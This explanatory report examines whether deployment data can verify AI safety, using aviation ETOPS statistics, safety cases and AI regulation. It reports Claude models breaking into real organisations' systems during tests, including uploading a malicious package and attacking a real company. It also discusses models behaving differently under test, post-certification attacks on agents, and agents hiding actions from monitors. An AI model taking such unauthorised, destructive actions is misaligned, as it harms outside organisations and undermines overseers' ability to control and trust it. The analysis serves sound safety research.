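Another approach is to extrapolate from a test set to a larger number of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce a given behaviour, even if it never does during the test. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. In a simplified example, the riskiest of 1,000 queries might produce the behaviour once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 10,000 once in 100,000. If the trend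 continued, the riskiest of a million queries would produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

The method can forecast well beyond the number of queries tested, which direct counting cannot do. It assumes that the trend continues and that future queries resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts as real use accumulates, which would show whether the trend holds. A new tool or a new use of the model could still create failures that no earlier query would have produced.

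### Anthropic's four incidents

For the most serious events, there may be no rate to forecast, only an incident that someone discovers later. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a configuration mistake.

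In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's. The other two incidents involved an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

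Anthropic found these incidents by searching old records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found the fourth, which had happened seven months earlier, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from unrelated tests. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

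The four incidents involved seven separate runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Dividing by the number of transcripts gives very different answers depending on the search:

- First search: 6 runs ÷ 141,000 ≈ 1 in 23,500
- Wider search: 7 runs ÷ 481 million ≈ 1 in 69 million

Neither is a good measure of how likely the models were to do this. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no opportunity for a break-in, and adding another billion like them would lower the rate without making any model safer. A better denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a hacking task, no safeguards and a working internet connection it had been told it didn't have. That number may be far below 141,000, which would make the rate much higher. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so hours of work might be a better unit than runs.

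The seven runs are also not independent, because they all came from one partner's tests with the same kind of mistake. The number of incidents depended at least as much on how many tests had that mistake as on the models.

It therefore makes sense to split the rate, as the FAA does with its hazard ratios, into how often a model gets such an opportunity and how often it then does harm. Anthropic estimated the second part with a simulated test that contained the same kind of mistake and had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

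If one test run in 10,000 offered such an opportunity, those figures would mean about eight harmful runs per 100,000 for Mythos 5 and three for the newer models. Isolating the tests properly would reduce both numbers much further. But Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

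The count of four is uncertain. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of all incidents would still have a 6% chance of doing so. The count also depends on how an incident is defined. It leaves out one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

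Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models' reasoning often referred to the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models misread strong evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A count of model misbehaviour would have excluded these incidents in July and included them in September.

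The company's pre-release tests had not warned of behaviour this serious, and it has since added tests based on the incidents. After one of OpenAI's long-running models took unwanted actions inside OpenAI, the company paused the model and likewise turned the failures into new tests. It found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour when the model returned to use.

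## Could deployment data verify the safety of an AI model?

Deployment data could show within weeks how often a widely used AI model fails in common, easily recognised ways, but they cannot yet show that the model is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The main reasons are that monitors miss failures, companies replace their models within months, and nobody has an accepted way to infer the chance of a catastrophe from smaller failures. A shortage of data is a lesser problem, because popular models can complete tasks much faster than airliners accumulate flight hours.

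ETOPS relies on five things, which the table compares with the position for AI models.

| What ETOPS relies on | Twin-engine airliners | AI models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A defined event | An engine shutdown in flight | Laws, companies and incident databases use different definitions |
| Counted exposure | Engine-hours, which manufacturers report to regulators | Companies can count tasks and messages, but need not publish the totals |
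| A fairly stable product | Engines that change gradually over decades | Models that last months |
| A link to catastrophe | A formula for losing both engines, plus the study of shared causes | No accepted equivalent |
| An authority able to restrict use | The FAA and EASA can shorten diversions or ground aircraft | The EU has powers over general-purpose models, and American powers are less direct |

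### Agreeing on the event

Regulators have defined what counts as an engine shutdown, even for an engine that goes out and relights by itself. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares laws, databases and reporting schemes and finds no common definition of an AI incident. Most official definitions cover only harm that has already happened, while several public databases also include near misses. There is also no agreement on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

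Suppose a coding agent misreads the same kind of instruction in 100 tasks and deletes files each time. Anyone estimating the risk to users should count 100 events, but an engineer looking for causes may find only one fault. ETOPS counts every shutdown and lists the causes separately, and the same method would work for AI.

A company could avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a narrow event, such as an agent deleting data without permission, and keeping the definition fixed. But a narrow count leaves out other failures, just as the shutdown rate leaves out engines that keep running with too little thrust.

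### How many tasks would it take?

Suppose people give an agent 10 million tasks a week. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per task will occur about 100 times a week, so it would be obvious within days if the rate doubled.

Much rarer failures take longer to check. By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁹ failures per task requires 3 billion tasks without a failure. That would take nearly six years at 10 million tasks a week, or three weeks at a billion a week. The 787s with GE engines would need about 830 years to fly 3 billion hours, so volume may be much less of an obstacle for AI than for aviation.

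But at the same rate per task, a busier service also has more accidents. At a billion tasks a week, a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per task would happen about once a week. To expect no more than one in ten years, the rate would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹², and demonstrating that with 95% confidence by counting would take about 30 years without a catastrophe. Whatever the volume, as long as it stays constant, it takes three years without an event to show with 95% confidence that there will be no more than one a year on average. High volume therefore helps only with failures that society can tolerate occasionally.

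These figures also depend on monitors catching every event. If monitors catch only a fraction d of events, the bound from n tasks with no detected events rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). Unreported failures raise the bound for airlines in the same way.

At a billion tasks a week, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per task takes six weeks if monitors catch half of all events and 30 weeks if they catch a tenth. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If monitors caught the other 61.7%, the bound from monitoring alone would be 4.9/n instead of 3/n. The true detection rate would be lower if some incidents went unnoticed by both people and monitors.

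A loss of that size is manageable. But if monitors almost never catch a certain kind of failure, even a very long clean record is little evidence that such failures are rare. A company can estimate d by planting known failures in its data and checking how many its monitors flag. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, similarly calls for scheduled challenges in which someone independently retests the monitors. But people can plant only the failures they have thought of, and monitors may be worse at detecting others.

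Safeguards also leave gaps in deployment data. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a driverless car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what the car would otherwise have done, and the answer depends on the simulation. Similarly, when a company blocks a suspicious action by an AI agent, it does not see whether the action would have caused harm.

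### Identical copies

Every copy of a model is the same, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make them all fail. Suppose that each situation arises in m tasks on average, and the model fails in all of them or none. A record of n tasks then contains n/m independent trials, and the bound becomes 3m/(dn), where d is the fraction of events that monitors catch. If m is 100 and monitors catch half of all events, demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per task at a billion tasks a week takes 600 weeks, compared with three weeks if every task were independent and monitors caught every event.

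This case is pessimistic because a model can respond differently to the same request. The right value of m is also unknown. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) apply conservative Bayesian inference to this kind of uncertainty.

Copies can also fail at the same time. If a new instruction from the company triggers a fault, the fault may affect millions of tasks before anyone can react. Airbus and the regulators had 29 days to respond to the JetBlue upset, but an AI developer might not have that long to respond to a fault shared by a model's copies.

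### Harm that appears late or elsewhere

A coding agent could introduce a security flaw that nobody exploits for two years. By then, the model may be out of use, and its developer may never hear of the damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that evidence of an incident is often scattered among developers, cloud providers and the companies that build products on a model, so no one sees all of it. Some diffuse harms become known only when the people affected report them.

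The best reply is to count the model's actions instead of the damage they eventually cause. Aircraft inspectors look for cracks before parts break, and a company could check a sample of the code its agent writes for security flaws. It could also keep records and search them again when its methods improve. Anthropic found one of its four break-ins this way, seven months after it happened.

This works only for harms with a recognisable early sign. Such a sign would be much harder to find for a model that gradually worsened its users' judgement. Without one, analysts have to allow for the delay before harms surface. If only a quarter of such harms surface within a year, a year with no observed harms supports an upper bound on their rate four times as high as it would if all of them surfaced in that time. Keeping detailed records also threatens privacy. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers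 can sometimes recover personal information even from data that a company has pseudonymised.

### When a new model replaces the old one

OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in March 2026, then released GPT-5.6 Sol and, in September, GPT-6 Astra. At 10 million tasks a week, a model that stayed in use for all 26 weeks would complete 260 million tasks. A clean record would put an upper bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ on its failure rate per task, but by then a new model would be replacing it. Customers may not know when the product has changed. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, warns that a system can start failing its tests because the provider quietly updated the underlying model.

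Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what a cautious assessor can conclude about a new version from confidence in the old one. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case these doubts do not overlap, leaving 89% confidence that the new system also meets the limit. The assessor has said nothing about how bad it might otherwise be, so the calculation has to allow for a system that always fails:

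0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11

The worst-case failure probability is therefore about one in nine, despite the assessor's confidence in the old system. But a system that bad would soon fail, so the figure falls to 0.005 after ten uses without a failure and to 0.00104 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.001, the limit the assessor started from. If the assessor also gave the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, the figure could fall to 0.000037 after 10,000 uses without a failure.

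The same method gives a surprisingly favourable result for AI. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old model causes a given kind of disaster in fewer than one in a billion tasks, and 90% sure that the new model is no worse. About 44 million tasks without such a disaster would bring the new model's worst-case probability down to two in a billion. At 10 million tasks a week, that would take just over four weeks. If the assessor is only 50% sure that the new model is no worse, it would take about 29 weeks, slightly longer than the time between GPT-5.4's use in March and the release of GPT-6 Astra.

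Frequent replacement therefore doesn't rule out verification in principle, but the two starting beliefs are hard to justify. Being 99% sure about the old model requires either a very long record or a strong argument from its design. Being 90% sure that a new model is no worse is hard to justify from experience. GPT-5.4, for example, did worse than GPT-5.2 in several categories that OpenAI tracked.

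Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a seemingly cautious shortcut can give an overly optimistic answer. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start from the old system's estimated range of failure rates and update it with the new test results. But the developers may have fixed the obvious faults, which tests would have caught, and left the subtle ones. Passing the tests would then be weaker evidence about the new system than it would have been about the old one.

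New models also attract new kinds of work, so the product and its environment change together. In the driverless-car example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, 1,000 clean trials in the old conditions counted as about 120 in the new ones, even though the car was unchanged. The paper leaves software updates to future work. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) had already extended the earlier method to more general claims of improvement.

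### Attackers, and models that behave differently under test

Many people look for ways around an AI model's safeguards, whereas airline passengers rarely try to make the engines fail. Suppose one task in 100,000 is an attack and one attack in 1,000 succeeds. Successful attacks then make up 10⁻⁸ of all tasks. If someone publishes a method that works half the time and attackers switch to it, the rate rises 500-fold to 5 × 10⁻⁶, even though the model has not changed. The model's earlier record could not have ruled out this increase.

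The natural response is to keep monitoring. At 10 million tasks a week, the new method would succeed about seven times a day, often enough for a competent monitor to notice. Monitoring is adequate when each success does limited harm, but not when a single success could be catastrophic.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses an attacker who waits until an assessor has certified an AI agent as safe, then alters the agent's inputs, such as the replies from its tools. A stricter test before certification does not solve the problem if nobody monitors the agent afterwards or can revoke the certificate. In trials with a simulated banking agent, attacks that began after certification caused about two extra security violations in every four tasks.

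The attacker did not need to know exactly when the assessment ended. In another experiment, an AI model controlling the attack received only unreliable hints, but its average estimate of the probability that the agent had been certified still rose from 7% during the assessment to 74% afterwards.

Singh also shows that continued monitoring can limit the damage if the assessor can withdraw approval permanently. In one set of trials, this cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks, although one drawback was that the agent completed fewer tasks. ETOPS approval similarly lasts only while the regulator remains satisfied with the fleet.

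A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Deployment data have an advantage here because the tasks are real. But a model could still behave well in ordinary work and do harm only in a rare situation that its record does not include. The relevant exposure is then the number of opportunities to do harm. If only 3,000 of 3 billion clean tasks gave the model a chance to do catastrophic harm, the 95% upper bound is one in 1,000 per opportunity, even though it is one in a billion per task. The record would be much less reassuring if the company then gave the model access to more sensitive systems.

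Simulated opportunities can fill some of this gap. Anthropic's simulation of its break-ins often produced severe harm, which counting ordinary tasks would not have revealed. But a model may recognise that it is in a simulation, which brings back the original problem.

### From small failures to a catastrophe

The ETOPS formula uses an engine shutdown rate to estimate the chance of losing both engines for unrelated reasons. AI has no comparable formula. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as being at an early stage, and they found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Researchers have used fault trees and similar methods to trace the causes of single incidents, but tracing causes does not predict how often a catastrophe would follow.

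One reply is to borrow the FAA's hazard ratio, the share of precursor events that lead to a serious outcome. Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised action in one task in 100,000, or about 5,200 times in a year of 520 million tasks, and none of these leads to a catastrophe:

- Bound on the hazard ratio: 3 ÷ 5,200 ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁴
- Bound on the catastrophe rate: 10⁻⁵ × 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ = 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ per task

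Applying the rule of three directly to the 520 million tasks gives the same answer. Counting precursors therefore helps only if engineers also know something about how a precursor becomes a catastrophe, as they do when two engines have separate fuel and control systems.

For AI, that knowledge could come from testing separate safeguards. Suppose the agent attempts a destructive action in 10⁻⁵ of its tasks, a monitor misses 1% of those attempts, and limits on the agent's access fail to stop 1% of the attempts the monitor misses. A destructive action would then succeed in 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ of tasks. Confirming that rate by waiting for catastrophes would take too long, but a company could test the safeguards by staging attempts. If both safeguards never failed together in 30,000 staged attempts, the 95% upper bound on their joint failure rate would be 10⁻⁴, which matches the 0.01 × 0.01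 in the calculation.

Testing the safeguards together matters because one cause could defeat both. An agent may hide an action from the monitor by using a permission that the access limits allow. If the access limits failed in a tenth of the cases the monitor missed, the catastrophe rate would be 10⁻⁸.

Sceptics can still object that staged attempts may be easier to stop than real ones, and that the calculation covers only the route to catastrophe that someone has described. A model that helped a person build a weapon, for example, would cause harm by a different route, most of it outside the company's systems. The second objection seems the hardest to answer with deployment data, because running more tasks does not reveal a missing branch of the fault tree unless something goes wrong along it.

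### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Several researchers have proposed using deployment data to update safety cases, like those Waymo prepares before each release. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gave a simple reason for doing so. Suppose a safety case claims that a mishap has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 10⁻²:

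0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

The doubt makes the overall risk about 10,000 times the claimed figure. A thousand missions without a mishap would almost rule out a mishap rate of 10⁻². But if the assessor cannot say how bad the alternative might be, the worst-case risk after those missions is still about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Strigini also recommends a backup claim that would hold even if the main argument failed. A backup claim of 10⁻⁴ would reduce the risk before any missions to about 10⁻⁵.

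*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies to driverless cars the kind of staged reasoning that Rushby and colleagues proposed for airliners. The developer or regulator first chooses an acceptable risk of a mishap. The method then calculates the confidence horizon, which is how much further the fleet can operate before reaching that risk. The calendar time until the next decision depends on how quickly the fleet grows.

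An AI company could do the same with tasks. Suppose it is 90% sure that an agent has no fault that could cause a certain catastrophe, and it accepts a 5% risk at each stage. Under the conservative method, each stage can be about three times as long as the clean record so far. After a clean first million tasks, the company could allow 3 million more, then 12 million, and so on. Five stages would bring the total to just over a billion tasks.

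This depends on the initial 90%, which is the weak point for AI. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning undermines established methods of verifying software. They expect their approach to work more easily for a heavy truck in a mine than for a car sold to millions of people for use on any road, and a general-purpose model is closer to the car. The calculation also assumes that the system does not change between stages.

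A more basic objection to staged release is that if the agent has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would eventually cause a catastrophe, releasing it slowly does not reduce that chance. Slow release helps only if a failure at small scale does less damage, or if precursors reveal the fault before the catastrophe. Staging therefore works well for harms that grow with the number of users, but it offers less protection against a single event that would be disastrous at any scale.

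Other proposals are more about procedure than statistics. Bishop and colleagues point to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, under which developers update the safety case with feedback from operation. Under *R-BED*, an approval has an expiry date and lists the conditions that would invalidate it and the monitoring that would detect those conditions. After a reassessment, the organisation can renew the approval, restrict the system or stop using it. The thresholds in *R-BED* are only illustrations, and each organisation has to justify its own.

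Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most safety cases for advanced AI do not yet work this way. They say AI developers use safety engineering's term without following its practice. A traditional safety case covers a system from its early design until it goes out of use. AI developers concentrate on the decision to release a model, and tend to argue that it is safe because tests have found no dangerous behaviour. The researchers respond that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and not just because test aircraft don't crash.

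Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are useful at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, one of them, Greenblatt, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", in which a team may write the safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues think this is a fault of badly made safety cases, since a good one should itself be a way of collecting evidence about risk.

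The sceptics have a point about incentives. A company that writes its own argument, chooses its own thresholds and holds all the data can usually find a reason to continue. Live data would make this harder only if the company fixed the thresholds in advance and someone else could see when the model exceeded them.

### Who must report, and who can restrict a model?

Aviation regulators receive a monthly list of engine shutdowns and can act on it. Governments receive much less information under the main rules for AI, several of which were not yet in force in December 2026.

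| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Incident reports | Power to restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with EU enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Serious incidents, for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products | Within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National regulators, once the rules apply |
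| California's SB 53 | In force | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None; the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | None; the state will be able to seek fines |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | No duty to report to the public | None |

The EU has the clearest powers. The duties for general-purpose models began in 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine companies until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's AI Office can now also demand access to a model and order a company to reduce a risk. The Commission says the office will normally try technical discussions with the company first. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15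 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and notes that models released before August 2025 have a transitional period.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and sets out how to monitor models and report serious incidents. The EU AI Office may struggle to check all this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes a delay to the Act's high-risk rules, but this does not affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

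California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, companies have 72 hours to report in New York and 15 days in California.

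Both definitions leave out most precursors. Anthropic's four break-ins probably would not have counted under either, because nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. An airline, by contrast, has to report an engine shutdown even if the aircraft lands safely.

The state laws also provide little information about exposure. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a report in New York must give the date, describe the incident, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. These requirements do not include the number of tasks, so regulators could not calculate an incident rate from the reports alone.

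Federal commitments are mostly voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers in the September accord: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. President Trump called it morally binding, but the White House announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

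On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could be very useful for checking how many failures a company's monitors miss, if the standards give them access to the data.

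A separate executive order in June allows the government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release, but companies do not have to take part, Newsday reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that the resulting framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released. This gap matters because incidents can happen during testing, as Anthropic's break-ins did.

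The federal government can still restrict a model by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This was stronger than most ETOPS restrictions, but it was not based on a published failure-rate limit. Neither EU nor American rules set a figure for AI models comparable to the ETOPS shutdown limits.
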